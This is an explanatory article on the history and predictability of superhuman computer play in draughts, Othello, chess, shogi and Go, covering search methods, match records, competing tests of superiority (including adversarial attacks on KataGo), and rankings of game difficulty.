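# The predictability of superhuman results in board games

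## The games, the programs and the record of results

Between 1994 and 2017, computer programs overtook the best human players of draughts, Othello, chess, shogi and Go. A superhuman result means that a program played better than the best humans under a stated test, such as a match with the world champion. Programmers had worked towards such results since the 1950s, and for much of that time predictions of when they would happen came from players and researchers, and later from surveys and forecasting sites. How predictable the results were depends on whether someone with the evidence available at the time could have known their dates or their order.

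Board games suit this question unusually well because their rules stay fixed for decades, a match ends in a score, and ratings put people and programs on a single scale. It is therefore fairly clear whether a forecast that names a game and a year was right, although people still dispute which match should count as decisive in a given game.

### Five games

In all five games, two players take turns and both can always see the whole position. Game theorists call this perfect information. Poker lacks it because some cards are hidden.

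A chess board has 64 squares, and each side starts with 16 pieces. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan's survey of how programmers built and measured chess machines, gives the typical number of legal moves for the player to move as between 30 and 40. Scoring a position roughly takes little computation, because material counts for so much. Taking a pawn as 100 points, programmers usually give a knight or a bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, then adjust the total for factors such as mobility, weak pawns and king safety.

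Shogi is the Japanese relative of chess, played on a board of 9 by 9 squares. A player who captures a piece may later return it to the board as their own instead of making an ordinary move. Exchanges therefore do not simplify the game as they do in chess, and these returns, called drops, add a great many legal moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on the program AlphaZero, describes scaling the random noise in the program's training to the number of legal moves in a typical position. The settings imply about twice as many legal moves in shogi as in chess, and about ten times as many in Go as in chess.

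Go players place stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, aiming to control more of the board than the opponent. Stones do not move once they are down, but a player can capture them by surrounding them. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), there are 400 possible positions in chess after one move by each player, and about 130,000 in Go. Go positions are also hard to score, because all stones are alike, so there is no material to add up as in chess, and whether a group of stones will survive may depend on a fight dozens of moves ahead.

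The remaining two games, draughts and Othello, are smaller, and both usually offer fewer moves per turn than chess. Draughts (checkers in American usage) uses only the 32 dark squares of a chessboard. Othello uses all 64 squares and two-coloured discs, which a player captures by turning them over.

### Ratings, ranks and stones

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number that means something only in comparison with another player's. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the higher-rated player can expect, per game,

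expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 200 points gives 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 76%. That need not mean 76 wins in a hundred games, since 52 wins and 48 draws come to the same score. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

A chess federation updates a player's rating by adding up the expected scores for recent games, comparing the sum with the points the player actually scored, and shifting the rating by some multiple of the difference. According to Regan, players rated 2200 or higher on the international scale are commonly called masters, the grandmaster title requires 2500, and 11 players had reached 2800 at the time he wrote. Garry Kasparov, who lost to the machine Deep Blue in 1997, peaked at 2851.

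The formula also gives a rating lead from a score. A player who takes a share s of the points has performed as if the lead were 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)), so a score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. If the player wins every game, s is 1 and the expression has no finite value. Scores of 6–0 and 100–0, both of which appear in the record below, are therefore good evidence of a large lead but don't show how large it is.

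Go has an older measure. Amateurs climb through the kyu grades to 1 dan and on to about 7 dan, and one amateur dan is worth roughly one stone of handicap. A 5 dan who plays a 2 dan would thus let the weaker player begin with about three stones already on the board. Professionals have a separate ladder from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. (Shogi uses dan ranks too, but there the stronger player gives a handicap by removing pieces.)

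Handicap stones let programmers test Go programs against professionals long before the programs could compete with them in even games. The University of Electro-Communications' *第3回『電聖戦開催』並びに対戦棋士決定のお知らせ* (2014) gives the terms of one such event, planned for March 2015. Cho Chikun, a professional with the honorary title of 25th Honinbo, would play the winner and runner-up of a computer tournament, and the organisers would set the handicap two days beforehand.

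### Deep search with a hand-written evaluation

A program that has the rules of a game can list its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. The resulting positions form a branching tree. In tree search, the program chooses a move by examining these continuations and scoring the positions they reach. No computer can follow a chess game to every possible end, so the program stops at some depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player). It then scores the positions at that depth with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number.

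The program then carries these numbers back up the tree on the assumption that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Let e(p) be the evaluation of a position p from the point of view of the player to move, and let p′ stand for any position one move further on. Then

v₀(p) = e(p)

v_d(p) = the largest value of −v_(d−1)(p′) over all legal moves

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

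The number of positions a search must examine grows very fast with depth. If every position has b legal moves, a search to depth d reaches b^d positions. With 36 moves, a typical figure for chess, a six-ply search reaches about 2.2 billion. A refinement called alpha-beta removes much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found one move worth 3 points and is now examining another. If the first reply it examines would limit the second move to 2 points, that move can no longer beat the first, so the program skips the remaining replies. When the program examines good moves first, alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2) positions. In the chess example, that is 36³, or about 47,000, the same number as a full search with six moves per position instead of 36.

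Chess programs further reduce computation by storing positions that can arise through different orders of moves and by searching unpromising moves less deeply. They use some of the saved computation to search more deeply into forcing lines, such as a series of captures or checks, because an evaluation made halfway through an exchange of pieces is unreliable.

In Go, with 360 moves available per position, searching six plies would require examining 360³ positions, or about 47 million, even with the best possible pruning. This is a thousand times the figure for chess. The programmer also still lacks a good formula for e(p) to apply at the end of the search.

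Deep Blue is the best-known machine of this type. It had 32 processors and evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attribute its success to several things besides speed, including a strong emphasis on search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. IBM also hired grandmasters to advise the team.

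Chinook, the draughts program, combined alpha-beta search with a hand-tuned evaluation and tables of endgames that its programmers had solved. By 1994 these tables covered 148 billion positions, so the search often reached positions whose true result the program could look up. Logistello, the Othello program, searched in a similar way, but its author, Michael Buro, fitted more than a million parameters of its evaluation by linear regression instead of tuning them by hand.

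### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method that changed computer Go, appeared in 2006. It samples continuations of the game and concentrates on the moves that look promising in those samples, without using an evaluation formula or trying to examine every move.

The program runs thousands of rounds for each move. In every round it follows a path down the tree of positions it has built so far, adds one new position at the bottom, and plays the game out from there with quick, largely random moves. It then scores the finished game, which is easy in Go, and adds the result to the tally of every position along the path. One random game is weak evidence, but over many rounds the share of wins after each move becomes a usable estimate of how good the move is. The program then plays the move it has tried most often.

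The walk has to balance two demands: a move that has done well deserves a closer look, and a move that the program has hardly tried may be better than its record. A common rule, UCT, takes the move with the largest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w the number of those tries that led to a win, N the number of rounds that have passed through the position, and c a constant set by the programmer. With N = 100 and c = 1, a move with 36 wins in 60 tries scores 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88. A move with 5 wins in 10 tries scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries it next, although its share of wins is lower. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the score depends mostly on the share of wins.

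This approach seemed strange to people in the field. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020), a computer scientist who had worked on chess, draughts and Othello programs, recalls that his generation grew up with minimax and the rule that a program must try all moves, because a harmless-looking one may conceal a deep attack. The new method deliberately skipped some moves. It still worked much better than minimax in Go and made programs considerably stronger, though not strong enough to beat the champions. It did not catch on in chess, where Silver and colleagues reported as late as 2017 that programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those using alpha-beta.

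### Neural networks and self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo tree and added neural networks. A neural network is a large formula with weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. One network suggested likely moves, so the search could ignore most of the others. A second network estimated who would win from the position alone. DeepMind trained the early version first on records of human games and then on games the program played against itself (self-play).

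Two successors simplified the design. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and extended nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi.

AlphaZero has a single network for each game. Given a position, the network returns a list of probabilities **p**, one for each move, and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game. Its weights start out random, and so does its play. Training then goes round in a loop:

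1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 800 rounds, in which **p** steers the walk towards likely moves and v takes the place of the random playout.
2. The search yields improved move probabilities **π**, based on how often it visited each move. The program picks its move according to **π**.
3. The finished game has a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
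4. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖², where θ stands for all the weights together.

The first term of this sum is small when the network has predicted the result well. The second is small when the network's move probabilities are close to the search's. The third discourages very large weights. Because a search usually finds better moves than the network alone, the network has a slightly stronger player to imitate, and the next search starts from a better network.

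The finished program examines 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the strong conventional program that Silver and colleagues chose as its opponent. They suggest that a network suits Monte Carlo tree search better than alpha-beta because of how each search handles the network's occasional large errors. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many estimates, so the errors tend to cancel, whereas the minimax used in alpha-beta picks out extremes and may carry the worst error through to the choice of move. They did not test this explanation separately.

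Go also suits such networks in ways that chess and shogi do not. A pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, and rotating or reflecting the position does not change the rules. In chess, a pawn moves only forward and follows special rules on certain rows, while a queen can attack from one side of the board to the other. AlphaGo Zero exploited the symmetries of Go by training on eight versions of each position. AlphaZero did not use this method, so that the same procedure would work for all three games.

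### The matches

The table lists the program's score first. In the chess matches against Kasparov, a draw counts as half a point for each side. Elsewhere, draws are listed separately. The dates for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are publication dates.

| Date | Game | Program | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1992 | Draughts | Chinook | Marion Tinsley | 2–4, 33 draws |
| August 1994 | Draughts | Chinook | Marion Tinsley | 6 draws, then Tinsley resigned the match |
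| August 1994 | Draughts | Chinook | Don Lafferty | 1–1, 18 draws |
| January 1995 | Draughts | Chinook | Don Lafferty | 1–0, 31 draws |
| February 1996 | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 2–4 |
| May 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3.5–2.5 |
| August 1997 | Othello | Logistello | Takeshi Murakami | 6–0 |
| 2007 | Shogi | Bonanza | Akira Watanabe | 0–1 |
| October 2010 | Shogi | Akara 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu | 1–0 |
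| April 2013 | Shogi | GPS Shogi | Hiroyuki Miura | 1–0 |
| October 2015 | Go | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| 2016 | Shogi | Ponanza | Takayuki Yamasaki | 2–0 |
| 2017 | Shogi | Ponanza | Amahiko Sato | 2–0 |
| May 2017 | Go | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | 3–0 |
| October 2017 | Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo (the version that beat Lee) | 100–0 |
| December 2017 | Chess | AlphaZero | Stockfish | 28–0, 72 draws |
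| December 2017 | Shogi | AlphaZero | Elmo | 90–8, 2 draws |
| December 2017 | Go | AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero | 60–40 |

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. They aimed to beat Marion Tinsley, who had lost five games in the four decades before he played the program for the championship in 1992. Tinsley won that match. Their 1994 rematch in Boston was to last 20 games, but after six draws he resigned the match and the title (Schaeffer, 2019). He cited his health, and within days doctors found cancer. The organisers then flew in Don Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team thought the second-best player alive. Lafferty drew a 20-game match with Chinook, played from 20 to 25 August according to the University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Lafferty*. He lost a longer match by one game the following January, according to the university's *Man vs.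 Machine World Championship*.

Kasparov lost the opening game of his first match with Deep Blue, in Philadelphia, but won the match. In New York fifteen months later, he won the first game and lost the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth game and the match. IBM describes this as the first time a computer defeated a reigning world chess champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. That August, Logistello won all six of its Othello games against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami. Buro's own University of Alberta list, *Tournament Results*, also gives this score.

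Shogi has no single match of this kind. Programs reached amateur dan strength in the 1990s and high amateur dan in the 2000s. In 2007 Bonanza, the winner of the previous year's computer championship, played one game against Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryuo title, and lost after overlooking a danger in the endgame. Three years later Akara 2010, which chose its moves by a vote among four programs, beat Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's professional. The Denosen, a series of matches between programs and professionals, started in 2012. *現役プロ棋士に勝ち越したコンピュータ将棋* (2013), an article in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, covers its second edition, in which the programs won more games than they lost. In the last game GPS Shogi, running on about 700 computers, beat Hiroyuki Miura, an 8 dan who stood second in the top class of the professional league.

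Ponanza won the two final Denosen matches, beating Takayuki Yamasaki in 2016 and Amahiko Sato, who held the title of Meijin, in 2017. The most accessible account of these matches is a language lesson, JapanesePod101's *Showdown Between AI and Shogi Master*, which is clear but a weak source. Sato had borrowed the program to prepare, played more than 150 games against it and won hardly any. The lesson presents him as the first title-holder to face a program, but Watanabe had done so ten years earlier. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (Takizawa, 2020) states that the top programs were by then stronger than the top human players.

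AlphaGo played its first match in private, beating Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional. DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016, so for about three months outsiders making forecasts about Go did not know of it. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul. The Chinese Weiqi Association later awarded it 9 dan, the highest professional rank. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then first in the unofficial world rankings, in China.

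The rows after that have no human opponent. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's three scores correspond to leads of about 100 points over Stockfish, 400 over Elmo and 70 over AlphaGo Zero. Each estimate comes from a hundred games, and the leads do not compare well between chess, shogi and Go because frequent draws in high-level chess compress the scale. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a larger test a year later, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish, 91.2% of games won against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

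## What counts as a superhuman result

A forecast can be scored only against a stated test, and writers on game programs have used at least five. Suppose someone in 1990 had predicted that a program would surpass the best human chess players before 2000. The prediction came true in 1997 if the test is a match win over the world champion, but it missed by about six years if the program needs a higher rating than any human has ever held.

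### From a single win to perfect play

The weakest test is one win against the champion in a normal game. A match win requires more than half the points against the reigning champion, in a series whose length both sides agreed on beforehand. Both events have exact dates, but luck plays a part in each.

A rating above every human's means that the program is expected to take more than half the points from anyone over many games. The rating is an average over the opponents and styles of play that the program happens to meet. Beating any human reliably is harder, because the program must also beat a person who has studied it and plays purely to exploit its faults.

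A program plays perfectly if it never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. This standard doesn't depend on how well people play, and a program that meets it may still not beat them reliably. If a game is a draw with best play on both sides, a careful human can keep drawing against a perfect program.

Winning a short match is weak evidence of being the stronger player. If two equal players draw half their games, as Deep Blue and Kasparov did in 1997, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Even a player rated 100 points lower would win about one such match in ten. Against an equal opponent in a game without draws, a player has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, as AlphaGo did against Lee Sedol, and a 13% chance of winning 3–0, as it did against Ke Jie. The chance of winning 6–0, as Logistello did in Othello, is only 1.6%,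 so this is the only one of the four results that is hard to attribute to luck.

### Draughts, chess and shogi

Chinook passed the single-win test in its 1992 match against Marion Tinsley, although it lost the match. It took the title in 1994 only because Tinsley resigned, and he died the following April, so nobody knows who would have won. Dating the draughts result to 1994 therefore counts the transfer of a title as a win. Chinook's victory over Don Lafferty in January 1995 does not settle whether it was stronger than the best human players either, since one win and 31 draws correspond to a lead of only about 11 rating points.

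The date at which chess programs became superhuman depends on the kind of evidence used. Two pages by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of progress in AI, imply different years. *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the change to the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) argues that the match does not show Deep Blue to have been the stronger player overall, and uses ratings instead. It puts the change in 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902, above both Kasparov's record of 2851 and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

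The two dates also refer to different machines. Deep Blue was a purpose-built computer that played a handful of public games against one man. The Swedish association plays thousands of games between programs on standard hardware, so its list shows when a program on an ordinary computer reached a given level.

The list's scale adds some uncertainty, because Elo ratings are relative and only games between programs and people can tie the list to human ratings. The possible error in the date is modest, though. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses the same list, gives the leading program of 1984 a rating of 1631. The top rating rose by about 58 points a year from then to Rybka, so if the list overrated programs by 100 points, it would put the crossing less than two years too early. According to the same post, the program Shredder 9 passed human level in 2005.

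The human record also changes. AI Impacts notes that chess programs have probably raised the top human rating, since the best players learn from them.

The Information Processing Society of Japan, which had organised the Akara 2010 challenge, ended its computer shogi project in October 2015 because it judged on statistical grounds that programs had caught up with the top professionals. No program had yet beaten a reigning Meijin. Ponanza did so in 2017, winning both games of a match against Amahiko Sato. That result is weak evidence of superiority, since an equal player would win both games a quarter of the time. Sato's heavy losses to the program in practice are stronger evidence, if the account of them is right. The society's date therefore looks sound, but a forecast that a title-holder would lose in public would have come true only in 2017.

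### Go in 2016 or 2017

Few observers would have counted the win over Fan Hui as the superhuman result in Go. The Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016), which appeared when DeepMind announced that win, quoted an expert who still ranked Deep Blue higher in absolute performance because it had beaten the best human. The expert considered superhuman Go "within reach".

Two months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. According to a later forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, everyone agreed that human dominance was over, even though Lee had won one game. But Lee was not clearly the best player in the world, and Go has no single world title to settle the question. If the standard is beating the top-ranked player, the superhuman result dates from AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie in May 2017.

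In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), written for AI Impacts, Katja Grace also chooses 2017. She grants that AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie that May do not prove that it was the better player, but adds that the version DeepMind revealed in October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. She argues that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would have won more than half.

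An 89% win rate corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points, so the October version was stronger than Ke unless the May version was more than 363 points weaker than he was. If the May version had been that much weaker, its chance of beating him 3–0 would have been less than one in 700.

This makes 2017 a safe date under the rating test. The argument assumes that rating leads add up, so a program far ahead of the May version must also be ahead of anyone the May version could match. Later experiments with Go programs found a striking exception.

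### Losses to weak opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict their replies. It first played early versions that did no search, then harder ones as it improved. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

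The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search rounds per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best humans. At ten million rounds, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly. It steers the game into unusual positions in which KataGo misjudges the safety of a large group of stones. Human amateurs beat it, among them a self-described novice on the team, according to the project's page *Human games*. (In that game the attacker was predicting its opponent's moves as if he were KataGo, which cannot have helped it.)

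No rating list can fit these results. By the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate puts the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, but the novice would have to be rated above the attacker, and KataGo far above the novice.

People can copy the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Other players have used the method against several more of the leading programs. Nobody has tried it on the AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie, but Wang and colleagues cite another group's attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero at 800 search rounds. The programs of 2017 may well have had weaknesses of this kind from the start.

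Repairs have only partly worked. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include a small share of training games that start from positions typical of the attack, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One won 56% of games against the KataGo of May 2024, even at 65,536 search rounds per move.

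They also tried two other defences. The first alternated training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The resulting program beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of games to the last one, even with 65,536 rounds of search. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender had 512 rounds of search but only 4% when it had 4,096, so the defence gave some protection against opponents it had not met. The second defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer program lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it.

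Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore such positions. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might remove the vulnerability. None of their programs met their standard of human robustness, which requires that no opponent can induce a game-losing blunder that a human would not make.

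KataGo is still superhuman by ratings based on ordinary play, but not by the stricter test of reliably beating any human. The result of the stricter test can change even when the program doesn't. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these faults before them. An observer in 2021 could reasonably have said that it reliably beat every human, but a year later the same version was losing to people who had learned the method. The rules of Go don't restrict where a player's knowledge comes from, so these wins count even though a computer discovered the method.

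In *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (Scientific American, July 2024), Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, says that his team now uses the narrower term "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, calls strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

### The handicap match of 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin chose two because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", while three would have favoured him. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his head start, which was worth about 18 points.

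Three games measure the gap only roughly. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of the three about one time in five, and Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently on these terms. The conditions also held the program back. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The match is evidence that KataGo is stronger in ordinary play, though perhaps by less than many had assumed.

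Eight days after the last game, KataGo's developers issued their first official release with transformer networks, which they describe as stronger than all earlier networks. They switched the training run to these networks starting in late August. Their announcements include no results against the known attacks. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested was a different and weaker network, so its defeats do not establish how the new ones would perform against those attacks.

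### Solved games

Only a proof can rule out an undiscovered weakness. A game is weakly solved when someone has established the result of best play from the starting position and a way for each side to secure at least that result. A strong solution does the same for every legal position. Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved draughts in 2007 and found it to be a draw, so a program that follows their solution cannot lose. Hiroki Takizawa reported a weak solution of Othello in 2023, also a draw.

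Chess, shogi and Go remain unsolved on their full boards. Wang and colleagues put the number of possible Go positions at about 10¹⁷² and assume that every practical program has weaknesses. Even on a 9x9 board, evaluations of Go positions are estimates. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a large collection of computer-analysed openings in which most lines judged to be draws have stayed stable since 2024, while the evaluations of some variations have changed considerably.

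The table gives the earliest date in the record that meets each test.

| Game | One win over a champion | Match win over a champion | Stronger than every human in ordinary play | Reliable wins against any human | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1992 | 1994, by resignation | Unclear before 2007 | None; unbeatable since 2007 | 2007 |
| Othello | 1997 at the latest | 1997 | 1997 | No agreed date | 2023, as reported |
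| Chess | 1996 | 1997 | 2005 or 2006, by rating | No agreed date | Not reached |
| Shogi | 2017 | 2017 | 2015, by statistical estimate | No agreed date | Not reached |
| Go | 2016 (Lee) or 2017 (Ke) | 2016 (Lee) or 2017 (Ke) | 2017 | In dispute since 2022 | Not reached |

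## Whether the order of the games could be foreseen

In a forecast of order, people predict only that programs will surpass humans at one game before another. The forecast includes no dates, so it can be right even when every date people attach to it is decades off. The simplest way to score a ranking of five games is to count how many of the ten pairs are in the correct order.

### Five measures of difficulty

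*Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) defines two measures of a game's size. One, the state-space complexity, is the number of legal positions that players can reach from the start. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares can be empty or hold either mark, which gives 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, but only 5,478 of them can occur in a game. For larger games, researchers have to estimate the number.

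Game-tree complexity counts lines of play instead of positions. In principle, it is the number of positions at the far end of the shallowest full search that would prove the result of the game. Nobody knows how deep that search would have to go in chess, so Allis uses the average length of a tournament game in plies, L, and the average number of legal moves, b:

game-tree complexity ≈ b^L

With an average of 35 legal moves per position and a game length of 80 plies, chess has about 10¹²³ possible lines of play. This number can far exceed the number of positions, because many different lines lead to the same position. The average number of legal moves, called the branching factor, is sometimes used as a predictor by itself.

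There is no agreed unit for how hard a position is to score. Regan argues in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) that size makes a game harder for people and computers alike, so anyone making a prediction should look for features that make it harder for one than the other. He names three such features, all of which favour the computer in chess: how far ahead tactical sequences run, how much tactics contribute to long-term strategy, and how many reasonable moves a typical position offers.

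The last measure is based only on human players. In his 1990 book *Ways of Thinking*, László Mérő counted the steps from an adult beginner to the world champion, with the stronger player at each step scoring 75% against the weaker. He called the total the depth of the game. Each step is worth about 200 Elo points. Regan rates a chess beginner at 600 and Kasparov in 1990 at 2800, which makes 11 steps. He gives the depths of the other games from memory.

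| Game | Legal positions | Game-tree complexity | Branching factor | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 10¹⁸ | 10³¹ | 2.8 | 10 |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | 10 | No figure |
| Chess | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹²³ | 35 | 11 |
| Shogi | 10⁷¹ | 10²²⁶ | 80 or more | 14 |
| Go | 10¹⁷² | 10³⁶⁰ | 250 | 25 |

The shogi sizes come from lecture slides by Hsu (2024), *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, and the other sizes from Allis. Hsu's estimates for draughts (10²¹ positions) and chess (10⁴⁶) differ from Allis's, but the order of the games is the same. Draughts has a low branching factor mostly because players must capture when they can.

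Regan points out that a game's depth can fall even when the game stays just as hard. If two players toss a coin before each game, play normally on heads, and let a second toss decide the result on tails, nobody can expect to score more than 75%, so the depth drops to 1. Depth also depends on whether one unit of play is a single game or a match. This is a problem in backgammon, where dice decide many single games, but less of one in the five games here.

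### How well the rankings fit

The first three measures rank the games in the same order: draughts, Othello, chess, shogi, Go. Depth gives the same order for the four games that have a depth figure. The five games can therefore test only this shared ranking, not which measure is the best predictor.

Programs first won a match against a champion in draughts, then in chess, Othello, Go (if the match with Lee Sedol counts) and shogi. The ranking puts eight of the ten pairs of games in the right order. It gets the order wrong for Othello and chess, and for shogi and Go.

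Going by playing strength changes both of these pairs. Othello programs were ready long before anyone arranged the 1997 match. Allis reports that one called The Moor won a game against the reigning world champion in 1980, and that by 1994 rating lists put several programs clearly above the strongest people. Shogi also moves ahead of Go, if the Information Processing Society of Japan was right about 2015. The ranking now fails on only one pair, because Othello comes before draughts. (This relies on Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, who rated draughts programs above the best humans and chess programs only level with the champion. The match results in draughts are too close to prove it.)

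Superhuman play may have come early in Othello because the game is hard for people. A single move can turn over many discs, which probably makes it difficult to picture the board several moves ahead. None of the measures of a game's size reflects this difficulty.

Five games can be ranked in 120 ways. A random ranking would put at least eight of the ten pairs in the right order 12% of the time, and at least nine 4% of the time. Even these figures overstate the evidence for the ranking, because the dates fall into two clusters. Three games came within about three years of each other in the 1990s, and the other two came within about two years of each other some two decades later. Within each cluster, the order depends on when someone scheduled a match and which test one prefers. The dates clearly establish only that shogi and Go came last, which one random ranking in ten would get right. The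 games also shared methods, and sometimes programmers, so they are not five independent trials.

The measures are even worse at predicting the length of the gaps. In December 2014, Regan noted that shogi's depth of 14 corresponds to 3400 on the chess scale, while the best chess program was close to 3300. This suggested that a superhuman shogi program was near, which was about right. At roughly nine years per step, the same reasoning predicts that Go, with a depth of 25, would take another (25 − 14) × 9 = 99 years. Regan warned against relying on this estimate because progress in chess had included sudden jumps, and two days later he added that neural networks trained on professional games had just made a leap in Go. AlphaGo beat Lee fifteen months after the post.

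### Games that separate the measures

Less famous games allow a better comparison, because the number of possible positions and the game-tree complexity rank them differently. Go-moku, or five in a row on a 15-by-15 board, has about 10¹⁰⁵ possible positions, far more than chess or shogi, but a game-tree complexity of only 10⁷⁰. Allis solved it in 1992, showing that the first player can win through a chain of threats that the opponent has to answer. Most of the possible positions are therefore irrelevant to the solution.

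Nine men's morris, by contrast, has a game-tree complexity of at least 10⁵⁰ but only about 10¹⁰ positions. Ralph Gasser solved it in 1993 by working backwards from finished games to store the result of every position in the middle and end of the game, then searching forward from the opening. A game can thus be solvable if either number is small. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) surveyed the solved games and concluded that game-tree complexity matters more than the number of positions. Their conclusion applies to solving games, however, and a program can beat every human long before anyone solves the game.

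International draughts, played on a 10-by-10 board, is a counterexample to the ranking. Allis estimates that it has 10³⁰ positions, a game-tree complexity of 10⁵⁴ and a branching factor of 4, all lower than for chess. Yet in 2012, fifteen years after Deep Blue's win, the champion Alexander Schwarzman beat the program Maximus with one win and five draws. Strong players draw this game so often that six games might be too few to show that a program is better, which makes the delay somewhat weaker evidence against the ranking than it seems.

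### Two forecasts of fifteen games

In 1990, Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg forecast how well programs would play fifteen games in 2000. They used five grades: solved, clearly above the world champion, level with the champion, grandmaster, and amateur. Hsu takes "grandmaster" to mean beating most human players, which is a generous reading. Allis reprinted the forecasts in his thesis.

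| Game | Forecast for 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Solved | Already solved in 1988 |
| Qubic (4×4×4 noughts and crosses) | Solved | Already solved in 1980 |
| Nine men's morris | Solved | Right, 1993 |
| Go-moku | Solved | Right, 1992 |
| Awari | Solved | Two years late, 2002 |
| Draughts | Above champion | Right, on Schaeffer's judgement |
| Othello | Above champion | Right |
| Scrabble | Above champion | Right, on Schaeffer's judgement |
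| Backgammon | Above champion | Too high; level with the champion |
| Renju | Above champion | Depends on the rules |
| Chess | Level with champion | Right |
| 10×10 draughts | Level with champion | Unsettled |
| Chinese chess | Grandmaster | Unsettled; professional 7 dan from 2007 |
| Bridge | Grandmaster | Too high |
| Go | Amateur | Right |

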